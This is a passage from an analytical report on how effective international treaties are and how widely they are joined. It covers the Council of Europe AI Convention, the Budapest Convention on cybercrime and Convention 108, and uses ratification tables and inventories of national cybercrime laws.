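The averages are also an unreliable measure of how much treaties achieve. To combine studies of child labour, pollution and trade, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that cuts a harm by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, scores 4. One that cuts a harm by 20%, with a standard error of ten points, scores 2. The first treaty has a tenth of the effect but twice the score because researchers measured its effect more precisely. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties outside trade may have been "insufficiently studied with rigorous methods", which does not mean that they are ineffective.

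States also don't add enforcement clauses to treaties at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the clause would reflect their commitment rather than cause the results. Downs and colleagues would add that states need penalties only where a treaty asks for something difficult, which would make treaties with penalties look less effective than they are. These two kinds of selection bias the average in opposite directions, and the average can't separate them.

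Two of the other findings bear on the Council of Europe. Treaties negotiated in small groups seemed to do better, and Poirier mentioned a threshold of about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that large negotiations weaken a text because every government has to be able to accept it. Treaties written in bodies for economic cooperation also had measurable effects, while those from United Nations agencies and human rights organisations did not. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, and far more than five countries could take part in writing the AI Convention.

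The evidence on timing is more encouraging for a treaty that has only just opened for signature. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier conclude that treaties work less through legal obligation and mainly through socialisation, meaning the contacts, publicity and shared expectations that build up while governments negotiate.

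At least part of it has a simpler explanation. States often change their laws in order to ratify, so a researcher who measures change only from the date a treaty binds them will find none. *Before ratification*, a study of trade agreements between richer and poorer countries, reports that developing countries adopted car emission standards after signing an agreement but before it was ratified. The proposed explanation is that a government which expects to gain from a treaty tries to please influential groups in the partner country so that the partner will ratify. On this account, contacts between officials play little part.

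### Human rights treaties and the problem of selection

Researchers have studied the effects of human rights treaties more thoroughly than those of any other treaties that resemble the AI Convention. Much of the debate began with *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the American law professor Oona Hathaway. She compared the conduct of 166 countries over almost 40 years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. States that had ratified a treaty often behaved no better than similar states that had not, and sometimes worse. She suggested that ratifying lets a government express support for a norm, which earns it credit and relieves the pressure to change.

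Her comparison depends on finding states that are similar. The clearest test case in the dispute over how to do this was the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept its Article VIII give up restrictions on payments for imports and other current transactions. In 2000 Simmons, whose theory of domestic pressure came later, showed that countries which had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein, a political scientist, replied in 2005 that states accept it when conditions already favour compliance, and that some of these conditions are not recorded in any data set. She built a model that estimated their influence and found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year by pairing states that had accepted the article with others that had been about equally likely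 to do so, and still found an effect.

Neither method measures a government's reluctance directly. Pairing works if the researcher has measured everything important that separates the two groups. Von Stein's method can allow for unmeasured differences, but only by assuming that they take a particular mathematical form, and the result can change with that assumption.

Yonatan Lupu, another political scientist, inferred something about what states want from their decisions on many treaties over the years, much as one might from a legislator's votes. In 2013 he used the whole record to place states on a scale, then compared members and non-members that had similar positions. Countries that joined the UN convention on discrimination against women improved their treatment of women more than similar countries that had not joined. He found no such effect for the convention against torture or the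 covenant on civil and political rights. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, had reported that ratifying the torture convention reduced torture in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, which was where she expected an effect. The two results can both be right, since an effect confined to some countries can disappear in an average over all of them.

A treaty can also look ineffective if researchers treat all ratifications alike. The sociologist Wade Cole distinguished states that had only signed from those that had ratified, and took account of reservations and of pledges to accept closer monitoring. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Not Just Window Dressing*, he examined four UN treaties in 148 countries and judged them more effective than some critics believed. Hui and colleagues also separated members with reservations from those without, which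 changed their result more than any other refinement.

All these comparisons need a reliable measure of how governments behave, and the political scientist Christopher Fariss cast doubt on the usual one. Scores for torture and political killing came largely from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Fariss argued in 2014 that the people writing these reports had become stricter over the decades, searching harder and counting more kinds of abuse, so a government could improve steadily and keep the same score. He corrected the scores by combining the reports with records of large-scale killing, whose standard had changed less, and found that respect for human rights had improved. In later work he found that states that ratified human rights treaties behaved better on the corrected scores, though the old scores had often suggested the opposite.

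That correction created a new difficulty, which the law professors Adam Chilton and Eric Posner identify by comparing Fariss's scores with ratifications of the torture convention. They warn that if conduct improves over the same decades in which more states ratify, scholars can wrongly conclude that human rights treaties have a positive effect. The worst finding in Hoffman's review also calls for caution. He and Poirier associate the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with a rise in child labour and worse human rights scores. But almost every country has joined the convention, most of them within a few years, so hardly any non-members remain for comparison.

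None of these researchers tested Convention 108, and a test would run into problems they have already faced. A state has to legislate before it joins, so comparing its laws before and after entry will miss most of the change. Many Parties also belonged to the EU, which had its own data protection directive from 1995, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate. Practice would be a better measure than law, but a rise in complaints to a regulator could mean more abuse of personal data or more people knowing their rights.

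### Estimating the effect of a treaty before it takes effect

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention is a closer model for the AI Convention than any of these treaties, because it is also a framework convention with broad duties and no penalties. It has too many members for researchers to rely on comparing them with non-members. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* instead compares cigarette consumption after the treaty with a projection of earlier trends. It finds no evidence that the convention sped up the global decline in consumption. This method needs long records from before the treaty, which exist for cigarettes because governments tax tobacco and companies count their sales.

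Nobody has records like that for the harms the AI Convention addresses. Lists of AI incidents get longer as journalists and regulators pay more attention, which is the same problem Fariss found in human rights reports. A fall in unfair decisions by public authorities using AI would be even harder to detect, because most of the people affected never learn that an AI system was involved.

Researchers could already test the effect of signing the AI convention. States began signing in September 2024, and if Hoffman and Poirier are right, most of whatever the convention achieves should appear early. But the EU's AI Act had become law the month before, and it would hide any effect of signing in the 27 countries where it applies, all of which helped to write the convention. The few other signatories chose to sign and may have been planning the same laws anyway. To separate the effect of signing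 from those plans, someone would have to record now what each of these states had already enacted or announced, before memories and government websites change.

For now, other treaties provide only a starting estimate of the AI Convention's effect. If the convention is grouped with human rights treaties that have no penalties, Hoffman's averages suggest an effect too small to detect. Comparing it with the Budapest Convention gives a higher estimate, but the mechanism that Hui and colleagues propose does not carry over. Attackers have reason to fear police who can obtain evidence from abroad, and the AI Convention gives police no such power. A larger sample would not help much with frontier AI, because only a few countries are home to the companies that build the most capable models. Any statistical test of the convention's effect on them would depend on even fewer cases than the three countries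 behind the 44% fall.

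## Who joined, how fast, and who stayed out

Researchers have to estimate what a treaty does to crime or torture, but they can simply look up who joined it, because official registers give the day on which each government signed, ratified or acceded. The Budapest Convention has spread to every region of the world and has grown fastest since late 2023. Convention 108 took in almost all of Europe over three decades and then eight states elsewhere, but has gained no Party since 2019. The AI Convention has 21 signatories and one ratification. Three other treaties help to put these records in proportion: the updates that the Council wrote for its two older conventions, and a cybercrime treaty that the United Nations (UN) opened in 2025. The entries in the Dutch government's treaty register and the Council's own lists add up as follows:

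| Treaty | Opened | Took effect | Ratifications and accessions | Of these, from outside the Council of Europe | Signed but not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | January 1981 | October 1985 | 10 by the end of 1990, 21 by 2000, 43 by 2010, 55 by 2019 | 9 | None |
| Budapest Convention | November 2001 | July 2004 | 68 in late 2023, 81 at the end of 2025, 84 in October 2026 | 39 | 2 |
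| Convention 108+ | October 2018 | Not yet | 10 by the end of 2020, 31 by 2023, 34 in June 2026 | 3 | 12 |
| Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention | May 2022 | Not yet | 2 at the end of 2025, 4 in autumn 2026 | 2 | 48 |
| AI Convention | September 2024 | Not yet | 1 in October 2026 | 1 (the EU) | 20 |
| UN cybercrime convention | October 2025 | Not yet | 3 in October 2026 | 2 | 92 |

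The nine Parties to Convention 108 that are not Council of Europe members include Russia, which ratified in 2013 as a member and remained a Party after the Council expelled it in 2022.

### The Budapest Convention's late surge

According to the Dutch treaty register, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty opened for signature on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004. The fifth ratification must therefore have come in March 2004, about 28 months after the opening. Convention 108 took almost 53 months to reach its fifth.

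Most of the later growth came from outside Europe. *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026), from the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Programme Office (C-PROC), which helps states write and apply cybercrime laws, counts every state with a formal link to the treaty, whether as a Party, a signatory or a state invited to join. There were 57 in January 2013, 71 five years later, 74 in February 2020 and 97 in December 2025. Those 97 are half the membership of the UN, and 81 of them were Parties. The number of European states has not grown since 2018, because all 46 Council members already had a link and only Russia and Belarus did not. Of the 23 states added since February 2020, eight are in Africa, six in the Americas, five in Oceania and four in Asia.

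Full membership rose even more abruptly. Sixteen states, all outside the Council, acceded in under three years, starting with Cameroon in December 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) and the Dutch register. Papua New Guinea acceded on 6 May 2026, and the treaty took effect there on 1 September. Seychelles acceded in September and Kazakhstan on 14 October, and both will become Parties early in 2027.

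Several changes could explain the surge. By then the Council had trained officials in nearly every country. Its cybercrime staff also helped simplify the accession procedure, according to a Council of Europe work programme. Applicants must show at least a draft law to implement the treaty, according to the Council's *Benefits of acceding*, and more states had such laws by the 2020s. Each accession also adds a police force that the other members can call on, so membership becomes more useful as the treaty grows. The Council's own case for joining rests on practical benefits such as compatible criminal laws, a legal basis for extradition and requests for evidence, and training.

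The month of an accession is a poor guide to when a state changed course, because governments seem to time the paperwork to coincide with conferences. Benin, Fiji and Kiribati all acceded on 20 June 2024, and São Tomé and Príncipe and Vanuatu on 5 June 2025, during the Council's Octopus conference on cybercrime in Strasbourg.

Accession also doesn't mean that a state is ready to use the treaty. Vanuatu joined before it had settled who would handle extradition requests, and asked other Parties to write to its foreign ministry in the meantime. New Zealand was better prepared, but used the treaty's flexibility to avoid changing some of its law. According to the Dutch register's log for the Council of Europe convention, New Zealand reserved the right not to allow interception of traffic data (records of who communicated with whom, and when) for offences with a maximum sentence below seven years.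 It also declined to extend its jurisdiction over crimes that New Zealanders commit abroad.

### Invitations that wait and signatures that never expire

In June 2026, 13 states had been invited to accede but had not yet done so. Invitations last five years, so the expiry dates on the Council's list show when most of them were issued. South Korea and Uruguay had held theirs since February 2023. By comparison, Seychelles acceded about 15 months after it was invited and Kazakhstan after three and a half years. Guatemala's invitation had four months left in December 2024 but now runs until April 2027, so the Committee of Ministers must have given it more time. Niger's invitation also had four months left in December 2024, but Niger is no longer on the list. Mexico's entry has no expiry date, presumably because its invitation is older than the five-year rule.

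Ireland and South Africa signed the convention more than two decades ago and have still not ratified it. Ireland is the only Council member that is not a Party. South Africa helped to draft the text, so it needed no invitation to join. Neither seems opposed to treaties on cybercrime, since both signed the UN's on the day it opened. They may have delayed partly because they lose little by waiting. They can ratify at any time and already sit as observers in the Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY), where the Parties meet and review how the treaty works.

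### Russia, China, India and the UN's treaty

Russia, China and India have no formal link with the Budapest Convention. According to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy, one of India's objections, which Russia shares, is to an article that lets police in one Party obtain data stored in another without asking its government, provided that someone with lawful authority over the data consents. Indian critics also argue that the convention's system for exchanging evidence does not firmly commit Parties to cooperate, and they would prefer a treaty negotiated through the UN. Australia, which joined in 2013, has publicly defended the convention.

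The Indian and Russian objections concern sovereignty and reliability, so lighter duties would not answer them. Even if India changed its mind, any Party could block its invitation.

The UN's alternative opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Russia and China signed that day, and India signed eleven months later. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 95 signatories, including the EU but not the United States.

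Ratification has gone much more slowly. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In *Unlimited Evidence Gathering*, the German technology site heise online expected that the EU's decision to take part would bring the count well over halfway to forty, provided that individual EU countries did not back out. A year after the treaty opened for signature, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified. The European Parliament had voted 497 to 91, with 46 abstentions, to consent to the EU joining (HowTheyVote.eu, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2026), but the EU had not yet ratified.

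When EU governments backed the treaty, Peter Hummelgaard, the Danish justice minister, spoke for them and cited the growth of online fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse. Civil rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use the powers it gives them for disproportionate surveillance and repression.

The first ratifications came with large exceptions. Qatar opted out of the three articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflicted with Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. All three ratifying states rejected the clause that allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam declared that it would carry out the treaty through cooperation agreements with other states and on the basis of reciprocity, which falls short of the firm promise to cooperate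 that Indian critics found missing in the Budapest Convention.

So far the UN treaty has not drawn states away from the Budapest Convention. Of its 95 signatories, 44 have ratified or acceded to the older convention, and six of the 16 states that have acceded to that convention since December 2023 have also signed the UN treaty. Kazakhstan signed the UN treaty in Hanoi on the first day and joined the Budapest Convention a year later. The T-CY's members have responded by urging states to carry out the two treaties consistently, especially their human rights safeguards, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

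### A protocol that asks for more

The police in the hospital example can have the foreign server's logs preserved quickly, but they generally have to go through the other country's authorities to find out who rented the server. The Second Additional Protocol would let them order the company directly to hand over the customer's details. According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, it also provides for direct requests to the firms that register internet domain names, faster help in emergencies and joint investigation teams.

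Twenty-two states signed the protocol on 12 May 2022, the day it opened. The fortieth signed 13 months later and the fifty-second in November 2025. Only Japan and Serbia had ratified by the end of that year. Hungary followed in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April (Council of Europe, *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*, 2026). The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, and the fifth had not come by autumn 2026, more than four years after the opening. The original convention reached five in just over two years, although it had no existing Parties to draw on and the protocol had more than sixty.

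Part of the delay is legislative work. C-PROC estimated at the end of 2025 that 30 to 40 countries were changing their laws to match the protocol. But the conditions attached by the latest two states also suggest some wariness. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* records that Hungary and Costa Rica both require a prosecutor, a judicial authority or another independent supervisor to issue or supervise each foreign order. Both also want their prosecutors to receive a copy of every order when the company does, with a summary of the case. Costa Rica may also tell the company to consult prosecutors before it hands anything over. The procedure would still be faster than a formal request between governments, but less direct than the protocol's main selling point suggests.

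### Convention 108 and its unfinished update

Seven states signed Convention 108 on its opening day in January 1981. Sweden ratified it after 20 months, the next five took between two and nine years, and Turkey ratified in May 2016, more than 35 years after signing. According to the Dutch register's list for the convention, every signatory has now ratified.

The dates also suggest that many ratifications had causes other than the convention. Of the ten states that joined the EU in May 2004, eight ratified Convention 108 between September 2000 and February 2003, while they were bringing their law into line with the EU's, which included a data protection directive. Hungary and Slovenia had ratified it earlier. Candidates for EU membership would have needed data protection laws even without the convention.

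The first Party from outside Europe was Uruguay, in 2013, when the convention was 32 years old. Seven more joined by 2019: Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cabo Verde, Mexico, Argentina and Morocco. No country has joined since Morocco did in May 2019. The United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, all Parties to the Budapest Convention, have not joined.

The modernised text, Convention 108+, is still not in force eight years after it opened, although 34 states have ratified it, whereas the original convention had eight Parties after the same period. Moldova became the 34th on 15 May 2026, and 38 ratifications are needed, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

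The difference is the number of ratifications required. Convention 108+ amends a treaty that already had more than fifty Parties, and its drafters presumably wanted to avoid a long period in which Parties followed different texts. The amending protocol at first needed ratification by every Party, and only after five years could it enter into force with 38. If five ratifications had been enough, as they were for the original 1981 convention, the new text would have entered into force in October 2020, following Poland's ratification that June.

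Ratification has nonetheless slowed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists eleven ratifications in 2023, none in 2024 and two in 2025. Twelve signatories have yet to ratify, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Russia and seven EU members (Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden). Ratification by any four of those seven would bring the protocol into force. EU rules already require much of what the protocol requires, so the seven members' delay probably reflects parliamentary priorities more than objections. The European Commission promised to support EU members at a meeting in March 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108* (2026). Nine Parties to the original convention, including Denmark, Mexico, Turkey and Ukraine,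 have not signed the protocol.

### The AI Convention after two years

The AI Convention had ten signatories on the day it opened and gained eleven more over the next 21 months, the last being Albania on 15 June 2026. The Dutch register for the convention lists the signatories as the EU, 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Only the EU has ratified the AI convention. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states, so that outsiders cannot bring a Council treaty into force on their own. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of its 27 members has signed individually. Unless one does, the three must come from the 15 Council members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.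 If four states, three of them from that group, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Some web pages describe the AI convention as already in force. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrote that the convention had passed the threshold for entry into force and would take effect on 1 November, and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway as having ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed. The Council's publicity can also make participation look wider than it is. A 2026 Council of Europe leaflet mentions 21 signatories "including all G7 members", but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU.

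The AI Convention's one ratification in two years is a weak result but not an unusual one. Convention 108 also had only one, Sweden's, 25 months after it opened, and every member of the Council eventually joined. However, governments drafted fewer laws on computers then, and the AI Convention lets a state keep the measures it already has, so it should be easier to ratify quickly, at least for states that have some.

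Governments have explained their support in general terms. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said the treaty would "further enhance protections for human rights, rule of law and democracy", according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. The EU had a more specific interest. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought it had signed to "internationalise the AI Act", so that governments and companies elsewhere would follow its priorities. He is quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes the convention as placing existing EU policy within an international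 framework. If that was the aim, the EU, which was the first Party to commit itself, had the least to change.

### Do easy terms bring in the states that matter?

None of the Council's treaties carries a penalty, so the lack of one cannot explain why 39 states outside the Council have joined the Budapest Convention and only nine have joined Convention 108. The benefits of joining probably explain more. Members of the Budapest Convention get help from foreign police forces, while members of Convention 108 mainly get easier movement of data, mostly to and from Europe. Downs and colleagues would expect fewer states to join a treaty that requires restraint than one that solves a coordination problem, but two treaties are too few to confirm this.

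The claim that states avoid demanding treaties gets mixed support. The Second Additional Protocol, which opens a country's companies to orders from abroad, has four ratifications, which fits the claim. Convention 108+ seems to be an exception, since it is stricter than the original and has 34. But 19 of those 34 states belong to the EU, whose law was already strict, so they had little to change.

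Easy terms have also attracted members without securing reliable funding. The T-CY depends on voluntary contributions because the Council's ordinary budget does not cover its work. In June 2026 it warned that its current project funding would run out by January 2027 and asked its 82 Parties and its observers to contribute.

Which absences matter depends on the treaty's purpose. For electronic evidence, the most valuable member of the Budapest Convention is probably the United States, because many of the largest internet companies are based there. For catching offenders, the absence of Russia and China is a serious gap, because the treaty does not help investigations that lead to either country. Small members can be useful too. If attackers move to countries outside the convention, as Hui and colleagues found, each accession by a small state such as Grenada or Kiribati leaves them one fewer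 place to go, provided that its police can act on a request.

The United States and China matter most to the AI Convention because their companies build the most capable models. The United States has signed it. It also signed and later ratified the Budapest Convention, but it has never joined Convention 108, which restrains companies as the AI Convention would. Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped draft the AI Convention, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed it. The Council cannot invite China to join until the treaty is in force.

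## Cybercrime laws before and after joining

C-PROC, the Council of Europe's cybercrime office, has counted how many of the UN's 193 member states have laws like those the Budapest Convention requires. By its count, these laws have spread quickly since 2013, including in dozens of states that have no formal link with the treaty.

### What the inventory counts

The inventory began in January 2013 as a review ahead of a UN meeting of cybercrime experts, and C-PROC has updated it regularly since 2018. It sorts states by how closely their law matches two parts of the convention. Articles 2 to 11 define offences such as illegal access and computer fraud. Articles 16 to 21 describe powers to secure electronic evidence, from ordering a company to preserve data to intercepting messages.

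A state has the offences "largely in place" if its law has specific provisions matching most of those articles, even if they don't comply fully. The next group has only some of the offences, and the last combines states that have none with states about which C-PROC has no information. For the powers, the tables count only the states that have them largely in place. Many others investigate cybercrime under general search and seizure rules. The Council of Europe explained in the June 2019 edition that C-PROC learns of new laws and drafts through its own projects in the countries concerned.

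The edition that the Council of Europe issued in February 2026, together with Council of Europe figures from December 2023, gives these worldwide totals:

| Date | Offences largely in place | Powers largely in place | Party, signatory or invited to join | Convention used as a guide or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 70 | 50 | 57 | 124 |
| January 2018 | 93 | 74 | 71 | 142 |
| February 2020 | 106 | 82 | 74 | 153 |
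| December 2023 | 131 | 99 | 91 | 163 |
| December 2025 | 134 | 104 | 97 | 164 |

The regions started from very different levels. These are the changes between January 2013 and December 2025:

| Region (number of states) | Offences | Powers | Party, signatory or invited | Guide or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 6 → 34 | 5 → 27 | 3 → 18 | 21 → 44 |
| Americas (35) | 10 → 24 | 5 → 19 | 8 → 18 | 22 → 28 |
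| Asia (42) | 13 → 21 | 8 → 12 | 2 → 8 | 25 → 31 |
| Europe (48) | 38 → 46 | 31 → 37 | 43 → 46 | 46 → 47 |
| Oceania (14) | 3 → 9 | 1 → 9 | 1 → 7 | 10 → 14 |

Africa has 28 of the 64 additional states with the offences. Asia has the fewest links with the treaty for its size, and half its states still lack most of the offences.

The surge in accessions since late 2023 came after the surge in legislation. The number of states with the offences rose by 25 between February 2020 and December 2023, but by only three over the next two years, when the number of Parties went from 68 to 81. So most of the new Parties almost certainly had their laws before they joined.

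### Legislating without joining

In December 2025, 134 states had the offences largely in place, and 97 states were linked to the treaty as Parties, signatories or invitees. Even if all 97 had the offences, at least 37 of the 96 states with no link to the treaty (39%) must also have had them. These included at least 16 in Africa, 13 in Asia, six in the Americas and two in Oceania. The true figure is higher if any linked state lacks the offences, and some probably do. In 2013, for example, Europe had 43 linked states but only 38 states with the offences. The same subtraction, done region by region, gives at least 18 of the 136 states with no link to the treaty (13%) that had the offences in 2013.

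Some of the history supports the view that the treaty was unnecessary because states pass cybercrime laws when they have cybercrime. *Banking system stability* (2025) dates the laws in a database kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and finds that 19 countries had a cybercrime law before 2000, when the convention did not yet exist, and that 53 more had one by 2010. The earliest dates are doubtful, since the list puts Costa Rica's law in 1970, presumably the date of a penal code that gained its computer offences later. New Zealand is a firmer example. In 2003, 22 years before it joined the convention, it made it a crime to cause a computer to deny service to its authorised users.

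States can also copy from sources other than the convention. Bangladesh's 2006 act copies a denial-of-service clause word for word from India's Information Technology Act of 2000. Neither country has joined the convention, and the Indian act predates it.

Alternatively, the convention may work as a model law, which any parliament can use without permission. By C-PROC's count, 164 states (85%) have used it as a guide or source, including at least one of the two European states outside it, Russia and Belarus. This test is generous, because a state passes if at least some of its provisions resemble the convention's in structure or concepts, or if its drafting papers mention the treaty. At least 30 of the 164 do not have most of the convention's offences.

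The totals don't show how many of the 37 outsiders with the offences drew on the convention. C-PROC counts 29 states that have not used it. Depending on how many of those are among the 37, between ten and all 37 of the outsiders drew on it. The office could settle the question by publishing the names of the states in each total.

Other evidence suggests that the answer is well above ten. By 2025, 186 of the 193 states had taken part in the Council of Europe's cybercrime activities, so almost all outsiders had had some contact with the treaty. Two of the 96 outsiders, Burkina Faso and Niger, had held invitations to join two years earlier. Nguyen and Golman (2021) studied the Pacific islands, where few states had joined by then, and concluded that the convention had profoundly influenced laws there. They attribute this influence to "state socialization", by which governments absorb one another's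 standards, combined with incentives such as help for the police.

Competing models for cybercrime laws have less institutional support. The Commonwealth has its own model law, and Digital Watch's *The cybercrime legislation of commonwealth states* (2013) describes a survey of which of 33 Commonwealth countries used that law, the convention or both. According to Wang's *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime*, the Budapest Convention is the only regional cybercrime treaty with the institutional capacity to shape what states treat as cybercrime.

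On this evidence, the Budapest Convention's text has influenced law well beyond its membership, and the legal duty to legislate explains much less of the change in law. Non-members' borrowing from the text already distorts any comparison with members, and the UN's cybercrime convention will make the comparison harder. The UN convention consists largely of provisions adapted from the Budapest Convention and two older UN treaties, so a state that implements it will also move up C-PROC's scale.

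### How reliable the count is

C-PROC calls the inventory "a cursory overview" and notes in the 2019 edition that it does not rest on a thorough assessment. The number of Asian states with the powers largely in place fell from 13 in June 2019 to 11 in February 2020, and the number in Europe fell from 40 to 37 by December 2023. Reclassification seems a likelier cause than parliaments repealing laws or courts striking them down, because C-PROC warns that powers are hard to judge and are sometimes found in secondary regulations. The tables also count states that have ever taken part in the Council's cybercrime activities. The count for the Americas went from 35 to 34 within eight months, which can only be an error because a cumulative count cannot fall.

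Errors of one or two states hardly affect a rise of 64. The bottom category matters more because it combines states with no offences and states with no information. It shrank from 62 states in 2013 to 12 in 2025. C-PROC opened in April 2014, and its predecessors presumably knew less about laws in distant countries, so part of the rise may be old laws that the office found later.

The office also has an interest in the result. In its activity report for 2025, the Council of Europe (2026) presented the rise from 70 states to 134 as the office's "direct legislative impact" and described the laws as in line with the convention. But some of these states may have legislated without the office's help, and according to a footnote in the inventory, the laws may not be fully in line with the convention.

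UNCTAD's separate count provides a rough check on C-PROC's. As of December 2021, UNCTAD's *Cybercrime Legislation Worldwide* lists 156 countries (80%) with a cybercrime law, with Europe highest at 91% and Africa lowest at 72%. In February 2020, C-PROC found at least some of the offences in the laws of 76% of African states and 88% of all states. The two counts are close, though C-PROC's is a little higher. Both measure only whether a law exists, not whether it would support a prosecution.

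In *DoS Criminalization*, Quazi Supan, a law professor at the University of Dhaka, examined the laws of 25 countries to see whether a prosecutor could use them against a denial-of-service attack, which need not involve breaking into a computer or altering any data. Of these countries, 22 were Parties to the cybercrime treaty and three had only signed it. Portugal, Croatia and Romania had clear provisions. In Armenia, Germany, Montenegro and the Czech Republic, the nearest offence was making a system unusable, and Supan doubted that this always covered a system that still worked but that nobody could reach. He concluded that most Parties did not define the offence clearly, and that Bangladesh and India, which were outside the treaty, had more explicit laws.

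Supan's study is harsh in places. It reports that France, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Ukraine had no legislation on denial-of-service attacks, yet its own table quotes a Lithuanian offence of disrupting the operation of a computer network. For France, it cites Article 323-1 of the penal code but misses Article 323-2, which punishes obstructing a data-processing system. Requiring a law to mention denial of service explicitly is also questionable, because the convention's drafters chose general wording to cover techniques not yet invented. The findings still show that a label such as "largely in place" can hide substantial gaps in a country's law, and the study period overlaps with the one in which Hui and colleagues measured the treaty's effect on these attacks.

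C-PROC also publishes a series of profiles that set national provisions beside each article of the convention, which is closer to Supan's method. The Council of Europe's *Kiribati Cybercrime legislation* (2022) is one example. A reader willing to go through the series could check many of the inventory's judgments, though the profiles also come from C-PROC.

### From draft law to membership

Applicants must show at least a draft law, so in most recent cases the law comes years before membership. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, began its reform in December 2020 with reviews and workshops that C-PROC supported. Australia's Attorney-General's office and the Council of Europe helped write the bill, which parliament passed in August 2021. The act replaced a few computer offences in a telecommunications act. The ministry in charge told the press that the new act was one of the government's obligations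 as it planned to join the convention (Island Times). The Committee of Ministers invited Kiribati to join in June 2023, and Kiribati acceded a year later.

This looks like a clear case of a treaty producing a law, and the Council of Europe uses it as its example of successful assistance. However, the Council's account dates the law to July 2022, while its country profile says parliament approved it in August 2021. The later date may be when the act took effect. The 11-month discrepancy matters when measuring how long after passing a law a state joins.

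Vanuatu almost adopted a different model. In 2016 its government, alarmed by bullying and intemperate talk online, drafted a bill that closely followed a text promoted by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Dan McGarry, a journalist in Vanuatu, describes the bill in Griffith University's *A New Standard for Pacific Cybercrime Legislation*. The bill would have punished spammers with up to five years in prison and security testers who hacked their own systems with up to seven years. It would also have made "illegal remaining in a computer system" an offence. The bill lapsed at the end of the year, and the public prosecutor and others started again with the Council of Europe's help.

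The new act passed in June 2021. According to CERT Vanuatu's *Vanuatu Deposits Instrument for Accession to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*, the government asked to join on 29 September and received its invitation on 8 December. Parliament did not approve accession until November 2024, and Vanuatu acceded in June 2025, four years after passing the law. In a notice with the same title, Vanuatu's Department of Communications and Digital Transformation said it planned to harmonise the 2021 act with three newer laws on data protection and online safety, again with the Council's support.

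The Vanuatu case is the best evidence that the convention changed the content of a law. Without it, Vanuatu would probably still have had a cybercrime act by 2017, but a worse one. C-PROC's inventory cannot show this effect, because it would have counted either bill as progress. The comparison with the ITU's text needs some caution, because McGarry relies partly on a critique commissioned by the Council of Europe, which had a rival model. The EU funded both efforts. ITU's *Establishment of Harmonized Policies for the ICT Market in the ACP Countries* records that the European Commission backed the ITU's programme for Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific.

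Papua New Guinea passed a Cybercrime Code Act in 2016, but accession became a priority only after unrest in January 2024. The cabinet issued a directive, government lawyers cleared the plan on 30 January, and the country sent its request to the Council in June. By December its delegates were attending the T-CY as observers (PNG Haus Bung), and the country acceded in May 2026. The treaty cannot have caused the original law, though it may lead to amendments.

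European members that signed in 2001 faced no such entry test, and their laws changed for a mix of reasons. In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 punished unauthorised changes to the contents of a computer. David Lennon, a dismissed teenage employee, sent his former company about five million emails, and a district judge held that he had no case to answer because a mail server exists to receive mail. An appeal court disagreed, but by then a parliamentary group had called for an explicit offence. Parliament passed a new provision in 2006, which took effect in England and Wales in October 2008, and the country ratified the convention in 2011. Supan presents this as an example of the convention's impact where governments have the political will. But the Lennon case and an EU framework decision of 2005 also added pressure for the change, so it is uncertain how much the convention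 contributed.

### What the help consists of and who pays for it

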